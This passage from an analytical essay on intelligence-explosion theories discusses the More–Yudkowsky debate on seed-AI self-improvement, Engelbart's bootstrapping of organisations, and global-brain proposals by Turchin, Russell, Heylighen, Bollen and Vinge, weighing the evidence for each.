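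Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised in the debate, and conceded several times that More could be right. He even strengthened it, arguing that all humans operate at about the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence but might also mark a bottleneck that every kind of mind runs into. He thought "the same place as all the other sentients" was not a bad guess for where AIs will stop improving.

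His main reply was that humans have never had the kind of self-improvement loop that a seed AI would have. Genes specify the brain's general architecture, and a low-level biological process fills in the connections, so becoming cleverer does not improve the process that builds a person's brain. The failure of human scientists to make themselves smarter is therefore weak evidence about what a mind that can read and rewrite its own program could do. This reply seems correct, but it shows only that More's evidence comes from a different kind of system, not that the AI's attempts would succeed.

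Yudkowsky also disputed the distinction between faster and better thinking. Deep Thought, a chess computer that preceded Deep Blue, had shown that enough brute computation in a simple search can improve the quality of the moves, and he expected human-level AIs to contain many such searches. Extra capacity might also let a mind perceive its material in finer detail. He wrote that six billion humans who know a trillion words between them have no advantage over an AI that has heard only a hundred words but has formed the concept of a "letter". That concept is the sort of better idea that More thought was missing. But the example assumes that added computing power would produce the concept, and chess is weak evidence for that, because the programmers had chosen the rules and the search method beforehand.

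Vinge replied to More less directly. He said that most people he spoke to doubted human-level AI itself, rather than the jump beyond it, and he described a future in which even human-level AI never arrives because engineers fail to manage large software systems. This places the shortage of ideas before human-level AI but does not explain how faster minds would overcome it. On the speed of the transition, he referred back to his argument that machines can run simulations faster than brains can. Simulation would let a fast mind avoid some of the waiting that More described, but only in fields that people or machines already understand well enough to simulate, and a science of intelligence may not be one of them.

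More's objection applies most directly to a copied human brain, which would begin with human ideas and only run faster. Yudkowsky asked himself whether he would take off if he could suddenly reprogram his own neurons, using only his brain's own resources. He did not know, and he thought he would accidentally cripple himself first. A mind in a computer could keep a backup and test each change on a copy, but it would still need some idea of which changes to try.

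## Organisations that improve how they improve: Douglas Engelbart's account

Douglas Engelbart, an American electrical engineer, looked for the improvement loop in groups of people at work. A group can try out changes to its own tools and habits and keep the ones that help, so it can start improving without a theory of intelligence. In 1951 Engelbart committed himself to improving how people deal with complex and urgent problems, and he spent the rest of his career on it. His strategy resembles Good's argument, with an organisation in place of the machine.

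### A person with tools, language, methods and training

Engelbart set out the theory in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. He started from the fact that nobody solves complex problems with an unaided brain. Someone with good senses, memory and reasoning who had grown up in a society without cars or telephones could not drive through traffic or call a committee meeting. Engelbart sorted what such a person lacks into four groups:

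- Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- Language covers the concepts into which a person divides the world, and the symbols that go with them.
- Methodology is the set of methods and strategies a person uses to reach a goal.
- Training is the practice that makes a person effective with the other three.

Engelbart called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He wanted to improve the whole system.

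To explain where the system's intelligence comes from, Engelbart imagined searching a computer for the source of its clever behaviour. A programmer could break the program down into simpler instructions, and engineers could explain those as circuits and then transistors, but nobody would find the intelligence at any one level. Engelbart concluded that it comes from organisation, or "synergism", in which parts working together achieve more than they could separately. He thought this was also true of nerve cells, and that tools and methods add further levels on top of the brain. "What possesses the amplified intelligence is the resulting H-LAM/T system", he wrote, so he saw even one person working at a computer as a system of many parts.

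Engelbart's theory leaves the brain as it is, so Yudkowsky's objection about tangled brains does not apply. Unlike Good's theory, it also does not depend on a future science of thought. Engelbart wrote that people could start with what they already knew.

A small change can have large effects because abilities depend on each other. Engelbart's example was an imaginary writing machine that lets its user copy passages from old drafts by running a stylus over them. At first it only saves typing. But a writer who can easily rearrange text can put ideas down in any order and sort them out later. This makes it practical to handle more complicated lines of thought and to keep special files that used to be too much trouble. Engelbart also tested the opposite case by tying a brick to a pencil to "de-augment" the person writing with it.

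Thirty years later, Engelbart's *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992) grouped these elements into a Tool System and a Human System. The Human System includes skills, customs, procedures, language and the way an organisation divides its work. He argued that the two must evolve together, because a new tool achieves little until people change how they work, and people then learn from the new practices what the next tool should do. Because nobody could redesign all of this in one pass, and an organisation has to keep running while it changes, he proposed to guide an evolution that was already under way.

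Engelbart expected the results to be different in kind as well as larger. His analogy was body size. A design that suits a five-foot creature also suits a six-foot one, but a mosquito as big as a human could not stand, fly or breathe. Computers had changed the speed and capacity of the Tool System far more than any earlier change that organisations had needed to adapt to within a few decades. He wrote that digital technology was a new kind of nervous system around which "higher forms of social organisms" could evolve. The analogy supports the claim that organisations will have to change their structure, but gives no reason to think the new structure will be more intelligent.

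### From one programmer to a team

Engelbart wrote in 1992 that he had been trying to improve organisations since the 1950s. But the abstract of his 1962 report describes its subject as the effectiveness of "the individual human being", and its research plan begins with one kind of worker, the computer programmer. He chose programmers partly because they can solve large, realistic problems alone, which makes experiments easier, and because anyone can check whether the finished program works.

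The most important reason was that the researchers were programmers themselves. If they built tools that made programming easier, they could use those tools to build the next ones, which Engelbart called the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. He recommended assigning a group of four to six people to get better at whatever programming their own research required. They should build a quick, rough version of each tool and start using it at once. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, they should turn to more careful scientific methods. He thought such research could probably "spiral upwards indefinitely". He described a group working this way as lifting itself by the bootstraps, and came to call the strategy bootstrapping.

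The 1962 report introduces teams in a fictional scene where a researcher called Joe demonstrates a finished system to a visitor. Joe explains that several people can work on the same material from separate stations. If two people want to change the same passage, each takes a copy and they merge their versions later. Someone who disagrees with a statement attaches an objection to it, marked as a point the team must eventually settle. Nobody can dominate the discussion, because the others seldom have to stop and listen.

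Joe reports that three people working this way seem more than three times as effective as one augmented person, and perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without the system. Engelbart invented these figures for the story, so they reflect his hopes. He also had Joe predict that the system would affect groups more than individuals, which is the central claim of a collective account.

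Engelbart then spent years building such a system, the oN-Line System (NLS), at the Stanford Research Institute in California. According to the Computer History Museum, much of the money came through Robert Taylor, first at NASA and then at ARPA, the US military's research agency. In December 1968, Engelbart gave a 90-minute live public demonstration of NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco, according to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*. He edited text on a screen with a mouse, folded documents into outlines and followed links between them. He also worked on a shared document with a colleague at the laboratory, about thirty miles away, whose face appeared on the same screen.

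The mouse became the best-known part of this work, but *Toward Augmenting the Human Intellect and Boosting our Collective IQ* (Engelbart, 1995) describes it, along with windows and shared-screen conferencing, as a secondary product of Engelbart's framework. Engelbart wrote that he viewed the computer "merely as a supportive tool". The Stanford Research Institute developed NLS over 13 years, and a commercial version, AUGMENT, lasted another 12. At its peak, the system ran on more than 20 large computers across the United States. The demonstration showed that the Tool System was feasible, but because the system's own designers performed it, it could not show how much more effective the system would make an ordinary organisation.

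### The A, B and C activities

Engelbart's later model divides the work of an organisation into three activities. A is its ordinary business, such as designing and selling a product. B improves how the organisation does A, and C improves how it does B. Most organisations do all three to some extent, though C often happens only by accident. Engelbart wanted each activity to have its own staff and budget.

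Engelbart noted that a major aircraft programme could involve two or three thousand people and as many as 6,000 supplier companies. Suppose that an aircraft maker's A work includes processing changes to parts, that each change must pass through engineers, suppliers and lawyers, and that the firm completes 100 a month. A team doing B work finds that most of the delay comes from people searching for earlier decisions, so it puts drawings, messages and objections into one linked system where anyone who opens a drawing can see what others have written about it. The firm can then process more than 100 changes a month.

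The manager responsible for C looks at the B team itself. Its trials take a year, and often nobody can tell whether they worked. The manager has the team measure each department before and after a trial, and brings in people who have run trials elsewhere. Trials now take six months and give clearer results, so the next improvements to A arrive sooner.

So far, help flows only from C to B and from B to A. Feedback begins when the B team starts keeping its own records in the linked system it built for the engineers. Each new trial can then draw on what the team learned from earlier ones. The manager uses the same system to compare trials across departments. The system was meant for designing aircraft, but it has now also made the firm better at finding improvements, including improvements to the system itself.

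Engelbart looked for abilities with this double use and decided that the best candidate was handling knowledge. He called it CODIAK, for the concurrent development, integration and application of knowledge. This meant collecting information from outside, recording discussions and decisions, and using both to keep plans and designs up to date. To support it, he proposed an "open hyperdocument system", in which people in different organisations could link to any passage of any document they had permission to see, whatever software they used. A permanent library would keep each submitted document under a catalogue number so that links to it would keep working.

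### Compounding or running away?

Engelbart described the three activities as three kinds of investment. Money spent on A gives a one-shot boost. Money spent on B raises the rate at which A improves from then on, and money spent on C raises how quickly that rate can increase. He compared the effects of B and C to the first and second derivatives of a curve, "single and double compounding, if you wish".

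The aircraft example shows what this means in numbers. The starting figures below are arbitrary, but the patterns of growth are general.

| Investment | Changes per month after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| A only: 10 more changes a month, once | 110 | 110 |
| B: another 10 every year | 200 | 300 |
| B and C: a gain of 10 in the first year, 12 in the second, 14 in the third, and so on | 290 | 680 |
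| Feedback: a gain of 10 in the first year, then 20% larger each year | about 360 | about 1,970 |

With B alone, output rises in a straight line. With C added, it eventually grows with the square of time. Only the feedback row compounds like interest, because each gain there is proportional to the one before. A fourth activity that improved C would make output grow with the cube of time, but the exponential growth from feedback would eventually overtake the growth from any fixed number of such levels. The loop therefore matters more than the number of levels, and Engelbart's remark about derivatives understates the importance of his own feedback paths.

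Even in the feedback row, output is finite on every date, although it ends up doubling about every four years. It would run away in the strict mathematical sense, reaching infinity at a definite time, only if the 20% itself kept rising fast enough as the firm improved. Engelbart did not claim this. "Indefinitely" in the 1962 report means without a known end, and he compared the possible gains to the improvement in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. An airliner of 1962 flew perhaps fifty times as fast as a horse could travel over a long distance. A fiftyfold gain in problem-solving would be finite, though large enough to transform a society.

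There is also reason to expect the percentage to fall, because people tend to find the easiest improvements first. Good's fourth step has the same weakness. Engelbart's loop is further limited because people have to learn how to use each improvement. He wrote that the mind learns in small steps, each of which depends on the ones before. If a department takes six months to learn a new practice, the loop's generation time cannot fall much below six months, however fast the computers become. As long as people remain in the loop, the account predicts a soft takeoff at most.

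### Sharing the work of improvement

A single firm might find C work too expensive, so Engelbart proposed that organisations share it. Since the mid-1960s he had been thinking about communities of people responsible for improvement in different organisations. A seminar handout by Engelbart and Engelbart (1994), in *Boosting Collective IQ*, uses the name "networked improvement communities" for them.

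Early on, firms objected that they did not want to share secrets with competitors and doubted that they could learn much from firms in other businesses. Engelbart answered that secrecy and differences between industries matter less in B work than in A work, and less still in C work. An aircraft maker and a bank, for example, do very different A work, and much of it is secret. But both face similar questions about how to run a trial in one department, and discussing these reveals little about their products. Competitors could therefore cooperate through the back door "while competing like hell out of our front doors".

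The community would begin by improving how it handled its own knowledge. It would use an existing hyperdocument system, which Engelbart called OHS-1, to specify and obtain OHS-2, then use OHS-2 to prepare OHS-3. Each version would help people design the next, which makes this the closest human counterpart to a seed AI that rewrites itself. Members would also write an electronic handbook on how to get better at improving, for themselves and for the B teams in their home organisations. Staff would rotate through the community and do most of their work from their home sites, so what they learned would reach their employers.

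Pooling the cost of C work saves money, since one advanced trial is cheaper than twenty separate ones. But C work is hard to fund for the same reasons it is easy to share. It is two steps away from anything the firm sells, and an organisation that contributes nothing may still be able to copy the results. Engelbart shows that firms could gain collectively, but each firm might still prefer to let the others pay.

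### Improving criticism and meetings

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a related proposal for society as a whole. His 1987 paper *Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge* described a public system of linked documents. According to Breeden's summary, a critic could attach a comment to a single sentence, and links would work in both directions, so readers of the original would also find the criticism. Readers would filter out comments they did not want, and authors would earn royalties. Drexler expected the system to help with complex questions such as acid rain, where chemists, economists and political scientists need to discuss each other's work.

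In this argument, knowledge evolves. People produce many ideas and repeat some of them, and criticism removes the bad ones. In print, a refutation may appear years later in a journal that few readers of the original ever see, so a refuted claim can keep spreading. Two-way links would shorten the delay. They would also give readers more reason to trust a claim that many experts had read without attaching a serious objection.

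Mark Miller developed the same case in *The Open Society and Its Media* (1994), published in a transhumanist magazine. He wrote that "it is in media that the knowledge of society evolves", and applied Engelbart's brick and pencil to whole societies. Karl Marx, he wrote, had tied a very large brick to a very large pencil. He argued that societies without open markets and open media were de-augmented in the same way as Engelbart's writer.

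In Engelbart's terms, hypertext publishing is B work for a whole society. It also allows feedback, because people could use the system to criticise proposals for changing it. However, it mainly speeds up the selection of ideas, so it would help much less where progress depends on a slow experiment or an idea nobody has had yet.

The World Wide Web then spread without the two-way links on which Drexler's scheme depends. An ordinary web link does not show up on the page it points to, so readers of that page cannot see who has linked to it. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", had long planned a worldwide system with two-way links, called Xanadu. On Project Xanadu's website, he complained that the Web had taken the niche his project was aiming for, but admitted that the project had been unable to deliver its software in time.

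Others later tried to add the missing links. At a colloquium of Engelbart's Bootstrap Institute, a speaker from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, described a project to bring threaded annotations and third-party links to the Web. The blog post *Some links* (2006) describes one such tool, CritLink, as a technical success that failed socially. Many people tried it, but it never gained lasting users. An annotation system is of little use to its first users because they have few comments to read and few readers for their own. CritLink's failure shows how hard adoption is, but not whether better criticism would speed up the growth of knowledge once enough people used such a system.

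Vinge's groupware proposal works on a much smaller scale. He wanted to use local networks to make human teams "more effective than their component members". He also proposed new rules of order for such a "combination organism", which belong in Engelbart's Human System. Traditional rules of order manage a meeting where only one person can speak at a time. Software removes that restriction, so a team needs different rules, such as who may change a shared text and when the group must settle a dispute. Vinge also expected a team to use shared databases much more conveniently than a conventional committee could.

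Engelbart's fictional team already follows some rules of this kind. When an objection appears beside a statement in a shared document, people can judge it on its merits without the speakers competing, which is how Vinge hoped to separate expertise from ego. Engelbart's and Vinge's proposals complement each other. Vinge named superhuman intelligence as the goal but did not explain how a combination organism would keep improving, whereas Engelbart described a loop for continued improvement and set a more modest goal.

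### The missing measure

Engelbart used "collective IQ" to mean how well a group handles complex, urgent problems together. A person's IQ is a score on a standard test and can be compared with other people's, but collective IQ had no such test. The 1995 article has the phrase in its title, but Engelbart gave no scale or score there and described himself as not "numerically oriented". He also gave no figures when he wrote that trials of AUGMENT "truly transformed how people performed knowledge work".

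In 1962 Engelbart wanted researchers to use whatever formal methods they needed to know when effectiveness had improved and to compare the value of competing innovations, though he expected early gains to be large enough to see without sophisticated tests. In 1992 he listed questions that people doing C work should discuss, including how closely to measure a trial group before, during and after a change. *The Engelbart Hypothesis*, Landau and Clegg's book of conversations with him, includes a chapter on measuring the effectiveness of a shared store of knowledge. But this work produced no agreed measure of collective IQ, and later attempts to measure the intelligence of groups belong to a separate line of research.

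The lack of a measure is a serious problem for this account because its claims are about rates of improvement. One good test could show that a team performs well. Showing that B work succeeds takes several tests over time, and for C work the rate of improvement in one period must be compared with the rate in another. By then the staff, the market and the computers will all have changed. Without a reliable measure, people doing C work could spend years adopting fashionable practices and not know whether any of them helped.

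Better computers make successful bootstrapping particularly hard to identify. Engelbart had studied miniaturisation before he committed himself to the project, and he relied on digital equipment becoming extremely small, fast and cheap. Chip makers would supply that progress whether or not his organisations improved how they improved. An organisation could therefore get better every year just by buying new machines, and its record would look much like that of one that had bootstrapped successfully.

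### Tools without the shared method

The spread of personal computers was a large, unplanned test of this account. From the late 1970s, millions of people bought machines with some of the features that Engelbart's laboratory had developed. Most early machines were not connected to each other, and their makers sold them as tools for individuals. Shared editing and video calls became common decades later, but without the rest of Engelbart's method. Few organisations have a separate C activity, and most people learn new software by themselves.

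Engelbart's users worked with a mouse in one hand and a five-key keyset in the other, on which they typed by pressing combinations of keys. The keyset was fast but took practice, and it never became nearly as popular as the mouse. Engelbart thought that the industry's emphasis on ease of use had helped computers gain acceptance but would hold back performance later. He wanted people to keep acquiring skill, as they do with a musical instrument or a second language, but buyers mostly preferred a tool they could use on the first day.

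Engelbart's followers reply that this outcome supports him. The Doug Engelbart Institute says he expected digital tools to run far ahead of human practices and push people towards automating their activities instead of augmenting them. In *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, it argues that research and market forces took a very different path and fell "way short of the true potential". Engelbart wrote in 1995 that the Web had shown people only a small part of what linked documents could do. He thought the missing element was a shared belief that great improvement was possible and that a practical strategy for it might exist. In the 1992 paper, he wrote that the most critical factor for success was cultivating the right way of seeing the future.

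The technology writer Jon Udell met Engelbart at a conference where Vinge discussed hard and soft takeoffs and Kurzweil showed a series of exponential curves. In *Accelerating Change 2005*, Udell (2005) concluded that Engelbart's programme of learning to collaborate on a planetary scale was a good idea to pursue while the singularity remained uncertain.

Engelbart's followers are right that he never proposed tools alone, so the spread of personal computers does not refute his proposal. But nobody has fully tried it, so there is also little evidence for it. Engelbart's laboratory did try part of it, using its own tools to build better ones for years, with a long lead over the rest of the industry. If bootstrapping compounded quickly, the laboratory should have pulled further ahead. Instead, the project lost much of its funding in the 1970s, several of its researchers left for Xerox's new laboratory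 in Palo Alto, and the system passed to a commercial firm. A group of a few dozen people that depends on outside money is a weak test of a strategy meant for whole networks of organisations, but its history does suggest that the gains from each round of improvement were too small, or came too slowly, to sustain the next.

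## The global brain: networks of people and computers as one intelligence

Engelbart's organisations are groups that somebody sets up and manages. Other writers looked for superhuman intelligence in a system that nobody runs, made up of all of humanity, its computers and the links between them. They called this system a global brain. On this account, people become parts of a superhuman mind, roughly as nerve cells are parts of a brain, rather than building one or becoming superhuman individually.

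The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen traced the idea's sources in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011). In the 1930s, the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone on Earth could consult. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, expected human thought and communication to form a "noosphere", a layer of mind around the planet that would grow into a single super-consciousness. Neither explained how a shared memory like the one Wells proposed could become a shared mind like the one Teilhard expected.

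### Turchin's metasystem transition

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist, proposed a general mechanism in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). The title echoes Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, but Turchin left out the theology and relied on Darwinian trial and error. His central concept is the metasystem transition. *The Metasystem Transition*, a Principia Cybernetica web page he wrote with Cliff Joslyn, defines it as the creation of a larger system S′ that unites several copies of a system S, possibly with variations, and adds a mechanism to control their behaviour and production. S′ is then called a metasystem.

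The standard example is the multicellular organism. Single cells can survive alone, and at first little more than physical attraction held groups of them together. Later the cells specialised, and a nervous system came to control the whole organism. Computers went through similar steps. A mechanical calculator does arithmetic, a stored program controls the arithmetic, and a translator for a language such as Fortran produces the program.

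Turchin saw the history of life as a series of these transitions, each of which brings the highest existing activity under control. Control of position is movement, and control of movement is a simple reflex. Several steps later, control of association is human thinking, and control of thinking is culture. He expected the next large transition to unite people in a "super-being" whose members would communicate through directly connected nervous systems. Turchin's institute had dismissed him after he defended Soviet dissidents, and he knew that others could twist this picture into an argument for a totalitarian state. He did not think that made it false.

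The definition is useful because it excludes some networks. A billion people with telephones are not a metasystem unless something also controls what they do. But a system can meet the definition without being intelligent. Turchin and Joslyn count an army of conscripts as a metasystem, and a new level of command can make a group less intelligent as easily as more intelligent.

### Russell, Stock and Lévy

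The British writer Peter Russell gave the idea its popular name in *The Global Brain*, which appeared under that title in 1983. His best-known argument, as summarised in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995), is that evolution has reached a new level of organisation several times when about ten billion units became tightly but flexibly linked. The paper's two examples are a simple bacterium, with about ten billion atoms, and the cortex, the outer part of the human brain, with about ten billion nerve cells. The world had 5.7 billion people in 1994, so it seemed to be approaching the threshold.

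Heylighen called Russell's argument a coarse analogy and objected that the brain has about 100 billion neurons. The objection is partly mistaken, because Russell's figure of ten billion was for the cortex alone, where modern counts give roughly 16 billion. The bigger problem is that Russell picks a few cases that fit and doesn't explain why the number should matter. The human liver, for example, doesn't think, even though it has far more than ten billion cells in constant chemical contact.

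Russell draws another parallel in *Towards a Global Brain*, a chapter from a later edition. He describes how neurons in an embryo multiply very fast for about five weeks and then mostly stop. The brain then develops by forming connections, and some adult neurons have as many as a quarter of a million. Human population growth is now slowing while communication links multiply, so humanity might be entering a similar second phase. This parallel is better because it emphasizes connections. However, natural selection shaped how brains wire themselves over a very long time, by removing animals whose brains worked badly. Planets have not gone through such selection, so there is no reason to assume that human communications will wire themselves into anything that works like a brain.

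The American biologist Gregory Stock extended the comparison to the rest of the body. His *Metaman* (1993) describes a global superorganism that technology is tying together, in which railways grow like arteries and communication lines like nerves.

The French philosopher Pierre Lévy kept individual people at the centre in *Collective Intelligence* (1994). He started from the observation that nobody knows everything and everybody knows something, and he wanted networks to coordinate this knowledge in real time and put people's skills to use. He rejected the anthill as a model because an anthill works without intelligent ants. His proposal could succeed by bringing the right people together, even if the network had no mind of its own, which puts it closer to Engelbart's ideas than to Teilhard's.

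### A web that learns from its users

In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that none of the proposals he had read explained clearly how a network would learn, think, solve problems or discover new concepts. He and his student Johan Bollen tried to explain this in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996). The paper starts from the similarity between links joining web pages and associations joining ideas. In the brain, associations grow stronger when people use the ideas together. But on the Web, only a page's author could change its links, and no author could survey millions of documents.

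Their companion paper sets out a remedy. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, give every link a strength, list the links on each page with the strongest first, and adjust the strengths by three rules:

- **Frequency:** when a user moves from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Transitivity:** when the user then goes on from B to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
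- **Symmetry:** when a user moves from A to B, the reverse link from B to A gains 0.3.

Suppose a web has three pages, Dog, Cat and Mouse, and all links start at zero. Ten users go from Dog to Cat and then to Mouse. By then the transitivity rule has created a shortcut from Dog to Mouse, and six more users take it.

| Link | After 1 user | After 10 users | After 6 more take the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
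| Dog to Cat | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Cat to Mouse | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Dog to Mouse | 0.5 | 5 | 11 |
| Cat to Dog | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mouse to Cat | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mouse to Dog | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

Mouse now ranks above Cat on the Dog page, although no author put it there. If the six users had gone through Cat again, the link from Dog to Mouse would have reached only 8, compared with 16 for the link to Cat. The rules never subtract anything, so a bad link drops in the ranking only when others overtake it. Transitivity and symmetry supply new candidate links and frequency selects among them, much like variation and selection in evolution. Longer shortcuts can also form. Once users can go directly from A to C, a further step to D strengthens a link from A to D, and a long path may eventually shrink to a single link.

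Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on a network of the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. The links started with small random strengths, and each word's page listed the words with the ten strongest links from it. Volunteers from the internet started at a random word and repeatedly chose the listed word they associated most strongly with the current one. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with more than 600 participants each time, and used the symmetry rule only in the second run. Participants made about ten choices on average before they lost interest.

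The networks quickly became orderly. The list for "mind" initially began with "table", "order" and "figure". After 4,200 choices across the whole network, it began with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The second network also formed groups of related words, such as one with "day", "week", "evening" and "century", though "side" ended up among the words for thinking. The groups in the two runs overlapped by 76%, despite different participants and random starting points. At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the second run had gained strength through the transitivity or symmetry rules before users began choosing them directly.

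The first run also had a problem that Bollen and Heylighen called the attractor effect. Words with many incoming links drew most of the visitors, so words outside this cluster were rarely chosen and stayed poorly connected. The symmetry rule reduced the effect by building links that led back out of the cluster.

The experiment is good evidence that simple local rules can gather associations from many people without a central editor. It is weaker evidence about the Web, because the participants had agreed to pick the best association every time. A person browsing the Web may click on a misleading title and leave at once. Bollen and Heylighen suggested rewarding a link only if the user stayed on the page long enough or followed a further link from it. Principia Cybernetica's *Learning Webs* describes a later plan to scale the reward to how interesting users find each page. Transitivity would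 also have required a change to the Web's basic protocol, because a server would need to identify the last two pages a user had visited. The scheme never became part of the Web in this form. Search engines and recommendation systems now learn from what people select, but companies run them centrally and choose what to reward.

The networks almost stopped changing, which may be the most important result for an intelligence explosion. This was partly because an extra point matters less once the totals are large. But the networks were also approaching the associations that their users already had, and after that these users could add little more. Continued growth would require a web that produces knowledge as well as recording it.

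### A web that answers questions

Heylighen and Bollen next proposed a "thinking" web. A user's query would give some pages an initial activation, which would spread along the links in proportion to their strength. Activation reaching a page from several directions would add up. Small programs called agents would carry the search across the network, splitting into copies at promising links and stopping when their share of the activation became too small.

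Heylighen and Bollen give the example of a dog that keeps licking a mirror. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" finds nothing if nobody has written about that exact behaviour. But activation could spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", leading to a document about animals that like to touch glass. They count this as thinking because the system combines concepts that nobody had linked before.

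Heylighen and Bollen placed "metarationality" above thinking. It is the ability to create new concepts and rules and so change one's own way of thinking. If the web found that most dogs recorded as licking mirrors also had a certain nervous disease, it could infer that the behaviour is a symptom, even if no person had noticed. This step could keep the process going after the network has absorbed what its users know. It is also the least developed part of the proposal. Heylighen and Bollen listed existing techniques for finding patterns in data, but admitted that nobody had integrated them.

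People would remain part of the system. When the web found a contradiction or a gap, it would send a question to the person most likely to understand the matter. With good enough brain interfaces, a thought might pass from one person to the web, to someone else and back again. To discourage people from using the web without contributing, it could require them to supply some knowledge in return for its help.

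Language models now answer questions like the one about the dog. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, writes that they can draw on immensely more knowledge than any individual has. This knowledge is collective in origin, because the models learned it from text that vast numbers of people wrote. But a person who consults a model is using one trained system, to which those other people contribute only through their past writing. Developers have therefore achieved much of what the thinking web was meant to do without first linking its users into a brain.

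### Vinge on minds without fixed edges

Vinge listed networks among his routes in 1993 but did not explain what would make one "wake up". He suggested only that if networked computers were built into enough everyday objects, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened". He expected the parts of such a mind to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, so that pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

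Vinge developed this in "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", an essay he wrote for a 1996 British science-fiction convention and later attached to his replies to the 1998 commentators. In it he looks for kinds of competition in which the losers do not simply die. Bacteria are one model, because they pass genes across a very wide range of types. A strain that loses in one place can still contribute to a later solution, such as resistance to an antibiotic. Vinge compared the bacterial kingdom to a library holding some four billion years of solutions, and to a search engine that recombines them.

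Vinge's other model was the business corporation. Corporations compete, but few people die when one fails, and its employees can take what they know elsewhere. Unlike bacteria, corporations change size all the time by merging and splitting. He imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Some of them would join into a very large mind to work on a hard problem, then separate into smaller ones, perhaps "of merely human size", for work that requires mobility.

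Both models show how knowledge can outlast the unit that discovered it, but neither describes runaway growth. Vinge noted that bacteria have been stable for a very long time and have limits they will probably never pass. Corporations also lose more than the essay accounts for when their staff scatter, since part of what a firm can do depends on how those people work together.

By 2010, Vinge was thinking about groups that already existed or could exist soon. In notes for a talk that year, Vinge (2010) described online groups as a "new zoology" of creatures living in a sea of society, computers and networks. In 2012 he gave a talk on "group minds" at Singularity University, a futurist teaching organisation in California. According to *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, by his host Brad Templeton, Vinge presented them as a path to the singularity that was more likely to be benign than AI alone.

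The 2012 taxonomy sorts group minds by features such as these:

- whether they form from the top down or the bottom up
- whether they have a narrow goal, as in crowdsourcing, or a broad one
- how they motivate their members
- how many members they have, from two to everyone alive (seven billion at the time)
- how long they last, from seconds to "forever", which Vinge jokingly put at ten years
- how fast they respond and change their goals
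- who governs them, which might be nobody, a charismatic leader or another group acting as puppeteer
- how quickly they spread, and how much harm they do

The list is a good guide to the variety of online groups, but it has no measure of how well a group thinks, so it can't be used to identify which groups could become superhuman. It would include both a flash mob and a research community without distinguishing which is more of a mind.

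Vinge's main evidence that large groups could work was Wikipedia. He wrote that around 2000 he would probably have expected vandals to cripple such a project, since breaking things is easier than making them. Its success made him more hopeful. He also predicted that groups with deep, real-time computer support would make the public the most powerful intellectual force of 2013 to 2019. That forecast looks wrong, because online groups did a great deal in those years but did not displace laboratories, companies and other organised groups of experts.

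### Does the network think?

A telephone network transmits what its callers say, but the callers do all the thinking. To show that a network thinks, one would need results that no member had beforehand and that depend on how the network combines the members' contributions. One way to test this is to keep the same people and change the connections or the rules. If the quality of the results changes a great deal, the organisation does part of the work, as Engelbart argued.

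Wikipedia partly passes this test. Heylighen attributes its growth to stigmergy, in which each action leaves a trace that prompts further action. For example, a reader who sees an incomplete article adds a paragraph, which prompts someone else to correct it. The finished article may contain more than any one contributor knew. Heylighen judged that Wikipedia was approaching Wells's "world memory" but was still far from an active, autonomous global brain.

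A brain also acts and learns from its mistakes. Bollen and Heylighen described this as a loop in which knowledge guides behaviour, behaviour has effects, and the system perceives the effects and corrects its knowledge. They wrote that the Web of 1996 "evolves, but does not adapt". Their learning rules carry out only part of this loop, because they adjust links to match users' choices, whether or not those choices are accurate. If most users associate a disease with the wrong cause, the rules strengthen the wrong link. Science is better at correcting errors, because experiments can show that most scientists are wrong. It is probably the best example of a thinking network so far, but it has existed for centuries without causing a singularity.

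Mayer-Kress and Barczys proposed outward signs of an emerging global brain. In animal brains, large groups of cells briefly fire in step, which may bind separate features into one perception. They therefore predicted short periods of synchronised activity on the internet, and groups of users that form in response to events, much as cell assemblies form in the brain. But millions of people watching the same football match also act in step, without working anything out. Because both signs are patterns of traffic, they cannot show whether the network itself is thinking or only carrying its users' thoughts.

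In the mid-1990s, the same authors measured how long signals took to make a round trip: about 70 milliseconds between two American universities, and about 500 to Japan and back. They expected such delays to approach those in the brain. People limit the pace here, as they do in Engelbart's loop, because reading a message takes seconds and thinking about it may take days.

Selfishness can also hinder integration. Heylighen notes that biologists consider transitions to a higher level rare, because free riders can take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. He replies that sharing knowledge can benefit the people who do it, since they keep what they share and gain reputation and corrections to their work. He adds that in closely connected groups, the majority puts pressure on anyone who breaks the rules. The first argument fits Wikipedia well. The pressure described in the second can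 make a group less intelligent, because it can also silence the only person who is right.

### Does a global brain need to be conscious?

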